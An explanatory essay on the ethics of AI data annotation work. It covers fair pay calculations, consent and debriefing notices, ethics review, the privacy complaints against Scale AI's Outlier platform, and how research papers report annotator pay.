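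Relias Media's *How much is too much?* reports that the bioethicist Neal Dickert favours "simple fairness" in paying medical research participants, meaning equal pay for people who do the same amount of work, such as visiting a clinic four times. Measuring that work by visits or by time rarely leads to different pay, because most people's clinic visits probably take about the same time. Labelling times differ far more, so the principle leaves it unclear whether two people who label 100 items at different speeds have done equal work.

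Paying per label with a top-up partly satisfies both ideas. The fast worker still earns more per hour, and the slow one reaches the floor. The top-up takes nothing from the fast worker, though someone who believes strictly in equal pay per label will still object that the slow worker gets $10 more for the same answers. US law already requires a similar top-up for employees on piece rates.

The requester doesn't have to pay for unlimited time. Just as an employer can dismiss someone who takes ten hours over a two-hour job, a requester can pay a slow worker for a first batch and then not invite them back. Turkopticon itself suggests basing bonuses on the mean or median time, in case a few workers are unusually inefficient, though earlier calculations showed how many ordinary slow workers that would leave below the wage floor.

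### Workers or research participants?

An annotator is mainly a worker if the requester wants to learn about the items, and mainly a research participant if the requester wants to learn about the annotator. The Mechanical Turk workers who labelled parts of scientific abstracts for He and colleagues were doing a job that any competent person could have done. Merrill and Srivastava wanted to know whether people could tell when a model had committed to deception, so they were studying the people as well. The same annotations can serve both purposes. For example, a company might use one set of comparisons to train a chatbot and to find out whether older and younger people like different answers.

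The distinction matters because people expect workers to earn a wage but often think of payments to research participants as a thank-you. Requesters can be tempted to use whichever description suits them, calling annotators participants when setting pay and workers when deciding whether to ask for ethics approval.

Workers need adequate pay and the right to stop whether or not their consent makes low pay acceptable, so a requester can avoid that question by offering both. With a piece rate, a real right to stop means paying for finished items. Someone who leaves after 60 of 100 items at 30 cents each should get $18.

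Bioethicists had already moved towards treating participants like workers. Dickert and Christine Grady (1999) compared several ways of paying people in medical studies in *What's the Price of a Research Subject?* Applied to an hour of labelling, the main options would work like this:

- **Market model:** the researcher pays whatever attracts enough people, which might be $5 for comparing chatbot answers and $150 for reviewing legal advice.
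- **Reimbursement model:** the researcher covers only people's costs. Someone working at home has almost none, unless the researcher also replaces lost wages, in which case a lawyer gets far more than a cleaner for the same task.
- **Wage-payment model:** everyone gets a standard hourly wage, close to what unskilled workers earn locally, plus something extra for discomfort or inconvenience.

Dickert considers the wage-payment model the most ethical, according to Relias Media's *Expert offers suggestions for standardizing subject payments*. Under this model, people in different studies get similar pay for similar time, and their pay stays close to what they could earn elsewhere. It therefore suits the work of comparing chatbot answers, but it fits expert work badly because a wage based on unskilled labour is meant for people who contribute mainly their time. A requester who needs a lawyer's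 judgement should treat the standard wage as a floor and pay extra for the skill.

Under this model, paid participants are wage earners, so they also have a case for things besides an hourly rate, such as a safe workplace, overtime pay, compensation for injuries and the right to form a union. Safety is hardly an issue for most labelling, but it could matter more than another dollar an hour to someone who spends weeks checking whether an AI model's images show torture.

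### Can pay be too high?

Researchers and ethics boards have kept payments low for fear of undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it interferes with someone's decision to take part in research. *Payment in challenge studies*, a paper on studies that deliberately infect volunteers, argues that this fear is overstated and can lead to unfair underpayment.

In *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) separate three worries. Payment might make people overlook a study's risks, tempt them to hide facts that would exclude them, or persuade them to join against their wishes because they need the money. They think there is good reason to dismiss the first worry, since experiments suggest that large payments don't distort how people see risks and may make them more cautious. Checks can reduce the second. Because of the third, they suggest a provisional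 payment limit of €100.

That limit covers only incentives, meaning money meant to persuade people to join, on top of their expenses and compensation for their time. Wages are compensation for time, so the limit doesn't apply to the $160 someone earns by labeling for ten hours at $16 an hour. Al and colleagues also accept that underpaying people for their time and trouble can be exploitative. The distinction between incentives and other payments seems to matter to people who review research. In a survey that Al and colleagues cite, 97 percent of 610 American research ethics professionals accepted reimbursing healthy volunteers, but only 58 percent accepted using financial incentives to motivate them.

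None of the three worries is a good reason to pay less for ordinary labelling. *Ethics of Buying DNA* points out that concerns about undue inducement assume that people face more than trivial risks, but comparing two answers about a tenant's deposit carries little risk. Good pay may tempt people to falsely claim a law degree or fluent Ukrainian, but the requester can test them. Some people may label reluctantly because they need the money, but the same is true of many ordinary jobs.

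High pay is a more serious worry when the work can cause harm, as with violent or sexual material, because it might persuade someone to keep looking at images that are making them ill. But cutting the pay would leave the images just as disturbing, and the people who still accepted the work would probably be those who needed the money most. The requester would do better to describe the material beforehand and limit how much each person sees.

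### Volunteers and students

Volunteers can label for nothing without being underpaid, because they come to help with a cause and not to sell their time. For example, 40 members of a tenants' charity might spend an evening judging a chatbot's housing advice because they want the public to know whether it's reliable. Their willingness to work unpaid doesn't show that $5 an hour is fair to someone who is selling their time.

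Crowdworkers come to a platform to earn money, and a requester who offers them $5 is buying their work. Whether a task is volunteering depends on why people take part, not on what the requester calls it. A company that asks applicants to label 100 items without pay is getting free labour from people who hope for paid work later. The charity's members would also have reason to feel misled if the evening's labels went into a company's product, even if they had all enjoyed themselves.

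Kates's argument about undercutting could also apply to volunteers. If the charity had planned to pay annotators $750 and then found people to do the work for nothing, somebody lost that paid work. This doesn't make volunteering wrong, any more than cooking for a friend wrongs a restaurant. The objection is stronger when a profitable company replaces its paid annotators with users who volunteer.

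A student with a small budget is a harder case, because the student may be no richer than the workers. Suppose the student has $100 and wants 500 comparisons that take two minutes each. After Prolific's fee of a third of the reward, $75 is left for the workers. That would pay $4.50 an hour for all 500 comparisons, which is below Prolific's minimum, or $12 an hour for 187 of them.

If the student is measuring how often people prefer one model to another, the smaller sample raises the margin of error from about 4 percentage points to about 7. That is still small enough to distinguish a model that wins 60 percent of comparisons from one that wins half. The full 500 at $12 an hour would cost about $267 with the fee, $167 more than the student has. Turkopticon suggests that students with no funding compare the extra cost of fair pay with what they already spend on their education, including textbooks.

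That may not comfort a student who can't afford textbooks. But if the student pays $4.50 an hour for all 500, the workers receive $125 less than they would at $12, in effect subsidising the thesis. The student can instead collect fewer labels, ask the department for money or trade an afternoon of labelling with classmates who also need labels.

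## What should workers be told about how their labels will be used?

Workers can earn a fair hourly rate for labelling without knowing what they are helping to build or what they are about to read. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue that language technology researchers had discussed the ethics of crowdwork mostly in terms of pay and working conditions, and had neglected how the tasks themselves can harm people.

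Some tasks can hurt workers at any wage. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to ethical research on language models, cites risks raised by Shmueli and colleagues, including psychological harm, accidentally exposing private information and unknowingly hiring vulnerable people. For example, a worker who grades a chatbot's replies to suicidal users may be suicidal too. Someone asked to invent a realistic medical question may describe their own illness. A requester who sees only an account number could be hiring a 15-year-old using a parent's account.

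### When labelling needs an ethics review

At an American university, an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) would normally look for such risks under the Common Rule, the federal rules for research with human subjects. Shmueli and colleagues found that the current version, the Final Rule, was not written with online crowdwork platforms in mind, which left a gap between the aims of research ethics and what language researchers did.

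Under the rule, someone is a human subject if researchers collect information about them by interacting with them and then study that information. The rule also covers research that uses identifiable private information. Many labels fall outside this definition because they describe the text rather than the worker.

| What the worker does | What the researcher studies | Human-subjects research? |
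|---|---|---|
| Finds the wrong legal deadline in an answer | The answer | Probably not |
| Does the same task and gives their age, so that the researcher can see who misses errors | The workers | Yes |
| Talks to a model that tries to change their mind | The workers | Yes |
| Chooses the answer they would rather receive, to train a chatbot | The answers, through the workers' preferences | Unclear |

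Preferences are the hardest to classify. "The second answer is friendlier" describes an answer but also reveals what one worker considers friendly. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) argues that the classification depends on whom or what the data and the analysis are about, which is hard to settle when the same workers provide information about both the answers and themselves.

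The paper also identifies a loophole. One team can collect labels along with workers' ages and political views, analyse only the labels, and publish all the data without names. A second team can then download the data and study the workers. Both projects might fall outside the definition of human-subjects research, because the first team didn't study the workers and the second never interacted with them or learned who they were. A single team that did both would need a review.

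Shmueli and colleagues argue that crowdworkers should count as human participants because researchers study their behaviour as well as their output, and that paying them doesn't remove the need for ethics approval. This is convincing for many studies but seems a stretch for someone who only checks a dinner menu for nuts. The risk to workers is probably a better guide than whether they count as participants, since a description of torture is equally upsetting whether the resulting label describes the passage or the reader.

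Shmueli and colleagues recommend assessing the risks using the three principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement behind the American rules. Respect for persons means letting people make an informed choice. Beneficence means limiting harm and weighing it against the benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly, which is a reason not to send the most disturbing answers to the worst-paid workers. A company that labels data for its own product without federal money can follow the same principles, even though the Common Rule doesn't apply to it.

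Shmueli and colleagues counted 703 papers that used crowdsourcing at three leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020. Only 14 of them, about 2 percent, mentioned that an institutional review board (IRB) had approved the study or exempted it. Some of the other researchers may have had approval and not mentioned it. Others may have decided for themselves that their study was exempt, though universities usually want the board to make that decision.

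An ethics review can also give workers somewhere to complain. At Earlham College in Indiana, the institutional review board's *Online Subject Pool Ethical Guidelines* (2021) require researchers to treat online participants fairly, as temporary contractors. Researchers must put the board's email address in the consent form and on the page where workers get their completion code. The board accepts an ethical responsibility to follow up on workers' complaints.

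### What a worker might want to know first

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) points out that workers may need certain information to decide whether to accept a task. But some of that information could bias their judgements, or a client may want to keep it secret.

Workers may first want to know whether an AI model wrote the text. If a message threatens self-harm, a worker needs to know whether a real person might need help. The usual reason for not telling them is that they might judge an answer more harshly if they know a model wrote it. In a comparison of human and AI answers, identifying the source of each answer could spoil the result, but the requester can still say that a model wrote some of them without saying which.

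The purpose of the labels matters too, because an advertising copywriter might gladly help measure how bad a model's slogans are but refuse to teach it to write better ones. Requesters may reasonably worry that workers who know they are training a model will try to steer it, for example by always preferring answers that favour their political party. But hiding the purpose doesn't stop workers from guessing. Díaz and colleagues note that workers who know little about a project's goals tend to judge unclear cases from the requester's point of view.

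Sometimes the requester doesn't know how the labels will eventually be used. If a university publishes labels for testing models, a company could later use them to train a commercial chatbot. The requester can still describe the planned use and warn workers that other people may use the data differently.

Some workers will care who the client is. Scale AI, which runs Outlier, counts Meta, OpenAI and the US government among its customers. In May 2026, it announced that the US Department of War had raised the limit of their agreement from $100 million to $500 million, as Rijo reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026). The agreement doesn't show that any particular Outlier task served the department, but workers who object to military projects need to know which projects are military to avoid them.

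Companies keep clients' names secret because competitors could learn what the clients are developing. Workers who know the name and admire the client may also rate its chatbot more generously. These are good reasons to withhold the name of an unreleased product, but weaker ones for hiding that the client is an army, because the description "a military customer" reveals little to competitors and may be all the worker needs to know.

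Workers also have an interest in whether the requester will publish their labels and personal details. Díaz and colleagues consider this especially important when the requester collects sensitive information. Even without names, a file that gives each worker's age, region and languages may make the only 67-year-old Welsh speaker easy to identify. In 2013, researchers showed that a Mechanical Turk worker ID could lead to a person's public Amazon profile, which sometimes included their name and wish list. Requesters have little reason to leave publication plans out of the notice, except that workers may not read a long one.

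The case for telling workers beforehand is clearest when the content is disturbing. Díaz and colleagues describe crowdworkers who had to transcribe conversations about trafficking children into sexual slavery, and note that workers often can't tell in advance that a job contains such material. Some also had to sign agreements that prevented them from discussing it, even to get support. In a lawsuit against Scale AI, Clarkson Law Firm similarly alleges that the company made workers view gruesome content without guidelines or support.

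Requesters should warn workers about offensive content, even though a warning could make workers look for it or lead the most sensitive people to decline, leaving a sample that is harder to shock. Neither effect justifies upsetting people who would have refused. Requesters may not know exactly what a model will produce, but they can use a small sample to estimate how common the problem is. If 2 percent of answers are graphic, a worker who reads 300 will see six on average and has only a 0.2 percent chance of seeing none. The warning should therefore tell workers how many such answers they are likely to see, not just that they are rare.

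Pay and rejection rules belong in the notice because workers can't judge an offer without them. In a survey cited by Díaz and colleagues, 94 percent of crowdworkers had had work rejected or not been paid for it. Requesters sometimes keep the rules vague to prevent cheating, but they can say "we reject only blank or random answers" without revealing which questions are attention checks. The ILO's Convention No. 193 also includes duties to inform platform workers, though it doesn't bind any country yet.

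### Hiding a fact until the work is finished

Blinding is a compromise for facts that would bias the labels. The requester hides the fact while people work and explains it afterwards, in a debriefing. Suppose a university wants to know whether people prefer a new chatbot to an old one:

1. Before workers accept, the notice tells them that they won't know which chatbot wrote each answer until the end.
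2. The workers compare the answers in random order, without names.
3. The researchers then explain which chatbot was which and why they hid it.
4. Anyone who objects can withdraw their labels and keep the pay.

The first step matters because workers can agree to have something withheld from them without knowing what it is. Similarly, the Common Rule can exempt some harmless experiments that mislead people, but only if participants agree beforehand that the researchers may withhold the purpose or mislead them about it.

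Blinding workers to a fact is appropriate when it would change how they rate an answer but not whether they would take the job. It's a poor way to handle graphic images, low pay or a military client, because workers who are told afterwards can't refuse work they have already done. A requester who isn't sure whether a fact would make workers refuse can ask a few people in the pilot.

Debriefing workers costs little. If 100 workers each spend an extra minute reading an explanation, paying them $12 an hour for that time costs $20. If each worker provides 15 labels at 40 cents each and four workers withdraw their labels, the researchers lose 60 of 1,500 labels, which cost $24. The loss may not be random, though. If all four dislike the company behind the chatbot, the remaining labels will make the chatbot look more popular, so the researchers should report how many workers withdrew.

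To let workers withdraw their labels, researchers have to keep track of whose labels are whose until the withdrawal deadline. That deadline should come before the researchers publish the labels or train a model on them. After publication, they can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded, and after training, deleting the labels from the dataset won't remove their influence on the model.

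Crowdworkers also talk to each other. If the first 20 people learn how an experiment works and describe it on a forum, the next 80 may no longer be blind. Researchers can give everyone a general explanation immediately and send the details once the study closes, but some people won't read a message that arrives two weeks later. Researchers have to tell workers straight away anything they need to know for their own safety.

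### A sample notice

Suppose researchers want to know whether people can recognise deceptive answers from an AI model. They could show workers this notice before they accept:

> You will read 20 short answers that an AI model wrote. Some are meant to mislead the reader about money or health. You decide which ones are and give a short reason. The task takes about 30 minutes, including the instructions and an explanation at the end, and pays $8, or $16 an hour. If you need longer, we will top up your pay to $16 an hour, for up to one hour in total. If you stop early, we will pay 40 cents for each answer you have judged. We reject only blank or random work. We are researchers at [university], and [funder] is paying for the study. We will use your labels to test whether people notice deception. We will publish your labels and reasons without your platform ID, age or location, so please don't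 write anything personal. Other people may use the published data to train AI models. The answers contain no violent or sexual material. We won't tell you how many are misleading or how we got the model to write them until the end, when we will also correct the false claims. You can withdraw your labels within 14 days and keep your pay. You can send questions to [researcher] and complaints to [ethics board].

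The notice takes about a minute to read and covers everything in the list above. It states that some answers are deceptive, because workers need to know that to do the task, but omits how many. Workers who knew that exactly 10 of the 20 answers were deceptive could keep count and adjust their later labels to match.

A worker who mistakes a misleading answer about medicine for an honest one could later act on it. The debriefing at the end of this study should therefore correct each false claim, instead of just saying that some answers were untrue.

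A company collecting data for its own chatbot would have to change the third paragraph. "We will use your labels to improve our products" is too vague, because it could mean fixing a spelling error or automating the worker's occupation. "A company will use your labels to train a model that writes advertisements" would let a copywriter make an informed decision about whether to accept the work, even if the company isn't named.

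### Planning with CrowdWorkSheets

Requesters can write such a notice more easily if they have already made the decisions it describes. To help with those decisions, Díaz and colleagues designed CrowdWorkSheets, a set of questions that dataset creators answer at five stages: designing the task, choosing workers, choosing a platform, analysing the labels and releasing the data.

Several questions concern what workers know. The dataset's creators have to record the exact instructions, any risks and whether workers heard about those risks before starting. At the release stage, they record whether workers know how the data will be shared outside the project, whether workers will hear about later changes, and how workers can withdraw. They also record whether they will try to track or limit how others use the dataset. Creators who answer these questions before launching the task can still add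 a withdrawal deadline or remove an unnecessary question about age, but it may be too late to do so afterwards.

Díaz and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary project to rate how toxic 20,000 tweets are. The researchers choose people who have experienced online harassment, because they may recognise it better. But the tweets may also upset these people more by reminding them of past abuse. The researchers therefore warn them about hate speech and slurs, and explain why they are collecting personal details and how they will store them.

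The researchers also tell workers the ultimate purpose, hoping to encourage thoughtful answers, and say they expect people to disagree. This suggests that openness can help the labels as well as the workers, though an imaginary project can't show this. Most workers in the survey by Huang and colleagues wanted to know the purpose of confusing questions, which gives the idea some support.

CrowdWorkSheets is read mainly by people who use the dataset, not by the workers who labelled it. A requester can complete every section by truthfully writing that nobody warned the workers and that they can't withdraw. Other researchers would then learn what went wrong, but the document wouldn't have helped the workers.

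### What workers learn in practice

Workers on commercial platforms often know in general terms that they are training AI. AlgorithmWatch describes John, a man in Brighton who noticed an advertisement for training language models on Outlier in December 2024. But workers can know this much without knowing what a particular project involves or what will happen to the results.

Contractors linked to Scale AI have described work that went beyond training models and included collecting material from social media and handling sensitive content, according to Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*. These individual accounts don't show how common such tasks are, but they suggest that "AI training" is too broad a description for someone deciding whether to accept a job.

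Some projects ask workers for existing work as well as their judgement. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that OpenAI has asked contractors, through the data company Handshake AI, to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from their past and current jobs. Even if OpenAI tells contractors how it will use a file, they may not have the right to share it. An accountant's old spreadsheet, for example, may belong to a former employer and contain clients' salaries, and the accountant can't consent on behalf of the employer or the clients.

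Workers may also object to helping automate their own occupation. The title of the Chinese report on Mercor that described Katya, the out-of-work writer, translates roughly as "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". A clear notice would let workers who have a choice avoid the projects they most object to, or ask for more money to do them. It wouldn't give someone like Katya another job, and many people who need the money would accept the work anyway.

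### The complaints against Outlier

Platforms also collect information about the workers themselves. On 27 October 2026, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It sent two to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. noyb explains its case in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), which puts the number of people working through Outlier at more than 900,000.

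Each complaint is on behalf of one worker. According to Rijo, the complaints were filed in four countries because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator leads the case. They concern tracking software, repeated identity checks and requests for personal data that noyb says the company never answered.

The Dutch complaint relies partly on a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026. The recording showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that one of those firms, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing. Reuters reported that the filings mentioned as many as 19 trackers. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a noyb lawyer, asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks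 someone is working on.

The identity checks use Persona, a verification company. Workers allegedly have to provide images of government ID and video of their faces more than once. Such checks can serve a real purpose, because a client paying for a doctor's judgement needs to know a doctor is doing the work. The regulators will have to decide whether the checks collect more than that purpose requires.

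The next day, Scale AI told Reuters that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", that it discloses its practices and that contributors have to consent to them. It said it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It also said it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*.

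Outlier's published policies support part of that reply. Its March 2026 privacy policy tells workers that the company may collect identity documents, facial measurements and activity records, and that it shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. The dispute is therefore partly about whether disclosing these practices in a privacy policy is enough to make them lawful.

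Under the GDPR, consent counts only if people are free to refuse, which is doubtful when refusing means losing paid work. One of Scale AI's tools records workers' screens on some projects. In its notice of 19 August 2026, the company says it relies on its "legitimate interests" for this recording, rather than on consent. The law requires a company to weigh those interests against workers' rights.

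The tool takes a picture about once a minute, so a four-hour session would produce around 240. The pictures can show other tabs, private notifications and information about other people. Scale AI says it normally deletes them after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. In severe cases, the company can suspend an account or withhold pay over a single picture. Workers have to switch the tool on themselves. They can refuse, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

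This notice gives workers much of what they need to decide about screen recording, including what happens if they refuse. But it covers only that tool. As Popular AI points out, it doesn't describe what the web trackers collect or limit Persona's separate face checks. A worker could read the notice carefully and still not know that LinkedIn had received details of the pages they visited.

Requesters need completion times to correct workers' pay, but they seldom need to record anything else for a simple labelling task. Those who record more can tell workers beforehand, as Gienapp and colleagues did. No regulator had ruled on the complaints against Scale AI by early November 2026.

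## What should a paper report so that readers can check the pay?

To check what annotators earned per hour, a reader needs the price per item and the time annotators actually took. Two widely used forms for researchers include questions about pay, but none about that time.

### What the forms ask

Authors submitting to NeurIPS fill in a form, answering each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) reprints the 2026 form with the paper's own answers. The question on crowdsourcing asks whether the paper includes the full instructions, any screenshots and "details about compensation (if any)". A note below it repeats the conference's minimum-wage rule. The form now asks for less detail about pay than an earlier version, which asked for the estimated hourly wage and the total spent on participants.

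The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs leading conferences on language processing. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* asks authors to state the amount paid for each task, including bonuses, and to explain how they estimated the time, chose the wage and decided it was fair. It also asks how they obtained consent, for example whether they told crowdworkers how the data would be used.

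Authors can answer "no" to any question on ACL's Responsible NLP checklist if they give a reason. Since EMNLP 2025, ACL has published completed checklists as appendices to accepted papers, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

The two forms also point to different minimum wages. ACL asks whether the pay is adequate for where the annotators live, while the NeurIPS rule probably refers to the minimum wage in the researchers' country. The Munich team that paid for comparisons of Ukrainian news articles could therefore cite Ukraine's minimum wage on ACL's form, but would probably need to use Germany's under the NeurIPS rule.

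Neither form includes questions about how many workers earned less than the wage floor, how much work the researchers rejected or which steps were unpaid. A paper could answer ACL's questions about price and time by reporting a price of 15 cents for an example that took about a minute in a pilot. The answers would be the same if workers in the main study took two minutes per example and earned half as much per hour.

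Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that authors complete such checklists without outside validation, and that peer reviewers seldom audit the answers.

### How often papers state the pay

*A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (Ørting, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 57 papers, published before July 2018, in which crowds labelled or outlined medical images. It reports that 34 percent of them gave no information about pay. Its table marks the reward as unknown for only 17 papers (30 percent), so the higher figure probably includes two projects that recruited nobody.

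Another 34 percent of the papers reported paying ten cents or less per annotation, and 24 percent used volunteers. Readers couldn't work out the hourly pay from the price alone, and very few papers compared the pay with a minimum wage.

Language researchers have since become more open about pay. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in ACL's conferences and journal. On a test set, the model matched the answers people had agreed on 80 percent of the time, about as often as two people matched each other.

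| What the paper says about pay | Tasks, 2018–21 | Tasks, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Annotators worked for free | 9.0% | 15.3% |
| Annotators received pay, but no exact amount | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| An exact amount | 18.1% | 31.8% |

The share of tasks with no information about pay fell by 26 percentage points, but only about half of that improvement came from papers that gave an amount. Among tasks for which researchers said they had paid people, the share with a stated amount barely rose, from 64 percent in the earlier period to 66 percent in the later one.

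The 31.8 percent figure probably overstates how often readers can check the hourly wage, because a price per item seems to count as an exact amount even if the paper doesn't say how long an item takes. The search also favoured papers that emphasise human annotation, and those papers may report pay better than others.

The ACL checklist, introduced in 2022, may not have caused the improvement in reporting. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task on how many relevant details the paper reported, such as pay and training. Scores were already rising before 2022 and rose more slowly afterwards. Conferences had also begun asking about pay before the checklist. ACL 2021's *Ethics Review Questions* included one on whether papers with new datasets described fair compensation for annotators.

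Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers on model evaluation left out pay, recruitment and training more often than papers that built datasets. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long texts written by AI models. Only 29 percent gave any information about payment, even a vague mention.

That is less than half the 63 percent of tasks for which the larger survey found some information in 2022–25. The larger survey included dataset building, and it counted authors' annotation of their own data as free work, even if the paper never mentioned pay. Leaving out all free work lowers its figure to 48 percent. The rest of the gap may arise because papers report pay less often for model evaluations.

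### From a full calculation to no number

Among the papers from 2026, the study of inflation news by Huang and colleagues came closest to showing a full pay calculation. It reported how much each student received, the number of documents, the expected minutes for each kind of work and the university's standard wage. Readers can therefore recalculate the hourly rate using the pilot's longer time, which lowers it from €18.30 to €15.59. If the paper had reported only "€18.30 an hour", the pay would have looked just as fair, but readers could not have checked it.

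An hourly rate alone is still better than an assurance with no number. A paper might say that its annotators earned "at or above the local minimum wage". Readers can't tell how much that is, or whether "local" refers to the annotator's location or the researcher's. The researchers must have known the amount to make the comparison, so they could easily report it.

Many papers don't use crowdworkers at all. In the survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, crowdsourcing fell from 47 percent of tasks in 2018–21 to 25 percent in 2022–25, while researchers increasingly used students, experts and other recruits. The survey relied on 12 annotators from two research groups, including professors and master's students. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that this work cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €88 for each of the 72 annotation tasks in their test set. That total helps another laboratory plan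 a budget, but to check the master's students' pay, readers would also need to know how many hours they worked and whether they were paid a wage for them.

Researchers who do the annotation themselves can make a project look much cheaper than it was. Ariel and Laban each scored all 4,134 chatbot answers in their study without being paid per annotation. Their guidelines limit a rater to 60 answers a day, so the work would have taken each of them at least 69 days. Anyone repeating the study with paid annotators would need to budget for that time.

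Papers should also distinguish authors who annotate from unpaid volunteers, whom the survey groups together as "free". Authors get a publication, but a student who labels for a supervisor may get nothing and find it hard to refuse. It would be useful to report who the volunteers were, how many hours they worked and whether the researchers had authority over them.

Mei and colleagues offer a sample paragraph as a minimum template for reporting human evaluation, but it omits pay, which is one of their own 20 criteria. The five annotators it describes, including an undergraduate, were all co-authors of the paper. Readers could have learned from one more sentence whether the students did the work as part of a paid job.

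### Is £9 an hour enough?

Ariel and Laban's study, published in October 2026, tested whether chatbots offer sympathy instead of the practical help a user asked for. They also hired two people on Prolific, at £9 an hour, to score 191 of the chatbots' answers, to check whether people who hadn't designed the scoring system could use it.

A reader might compare £9 with the UK minimum wage of £12.71 and conclude that the pay was too low. But Prolific lets researchers pay in pounds wherever they are, and both authors work at Israeli institutions. Under the likeliest reading of the NeurIPS rule, the relevant minimum is Israel's. To apply it, a reader needs to know:

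1. **When the raters worked.** A paper published in October may describe work done before that year's minimum wage took effect.
2. **Israel's hourly minimum on those dates.** A monthly figure also has to be divided by the right number of working hours.
3. **The exchange rate between the pound and the shekel at the time.** A change in the exchange rate could move the same £9 from one side of the minimum to the other.
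4. **Which hours the £9 covered.** It could be a rate for the time the raters really took or one based on an estimate.

Readers therefore can't tell whether the authors met the rule just from knowing that they work in Israel. A reader who thinks the floor should depend on where the annotators live, as ACL's form suggests, would also need to know the annotators' countries.

The fourth fact could matter most. For example, if the £9 hourly rate assumed three minutes per answer but an answer really took five, the raters earned only £5.40 an hour.

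The survey also began with four worked examples and a comprehension check. The time spent on these lowers the hourly rate unless the £9 covered it as well as the scoring.

### A model pay statement

The statement below would answer most of these questions. It describes an invented study in which people on Prolific compared answers from two chatbots. Three people judged each of the 400 pairs.

| Entry | Example |
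|---|---|
| Price | $15 for a batch of 25 comparisons, or 60 cents each. Each of 48 people completed one batch. |
| Estimated time and its source | 50 minutes per batch, including five for instructions. This was the median in a pilot with eight other people, and makes the pay $18 an hour. |
| Actual time | Median 52 minutes on Prolific's clock. The middle half took 44 to 63 minutes, the fastest person 31 and the slowest 95. |
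| Wage floor | $16.90 an hour, California's minimum wage in 2026. The researchers and all the workers were in California. |
| Workers below the floor | 22 of 48 (46 percent) before top-ups and none afterwards. |
| Unpaid steps | Finding the study and reading the notice. We paid 60 people 90 cents each for a three-minute screening test, whether or not they passed. |
| Rejections and top-ups | We rejected one blank submission, from a 49th person. The 22 workers below the floor took 66 minutes on average. We sent them $78.98 in total. |
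| What we told workers | Beforehand: the price, the estimated time, the top-up rule, and that we would use the labels to compare two chatbots and publish them without names. Afterwards: which chatbot wrote each answer. |

A paper should report how it estimated the task time, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the figure came from a pilot or a guess. Oppenlaender, Abbas and Gadiraju (2023), in *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing*, reviewed ten years of research and noted that papers often mention pilots only in passing. If the pilot participants were the researcher's own colleagues, "We estimated 50 minutes from a pilot" is incomplete, and the paper should report who they were.

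In the example, $15 pays for 53.3 minutes of work at the floor of $16.90 an hour. The median worker took 52 minutes and earned $17.31 an hour, so the estimate and the median both suggest that the pay met the floor. Only the share of workers below the floor shows that, before the top-up, almost half of them earned less than that. The slowest earned $9.47 an hour.

The top-up arithmetic is also correct. The 22 workers spent 22 × 66 ÷ 60 = 24.2 hours on the task. At the wage floor, that time comes to $408.98. They had already received 22 × $15 = $330, which leaves $78.98 in top-ups.

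Readers can use the entry on unpaid steps to apply a stricter standard than the researchers did. If, for every three paid hours, workers spent one unpaid hour looking for tasks, the median worker's hourly pay would fall from $17.31 to $12.98, well below California's minimum. The researchers didn't measure search time, but they listed it as unpaid, which avoids implying that $17.31 covers every hour.

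A dishonest researcher could still invent the times. Publishing a file with each worker's time, reward and top-up, but no platform IDs or personal details, would make that harder. It would also let readers check the pay against any wage floor. For this study, the file would have 48 rows. The statement could go in an appendix, since both forms accept information there.
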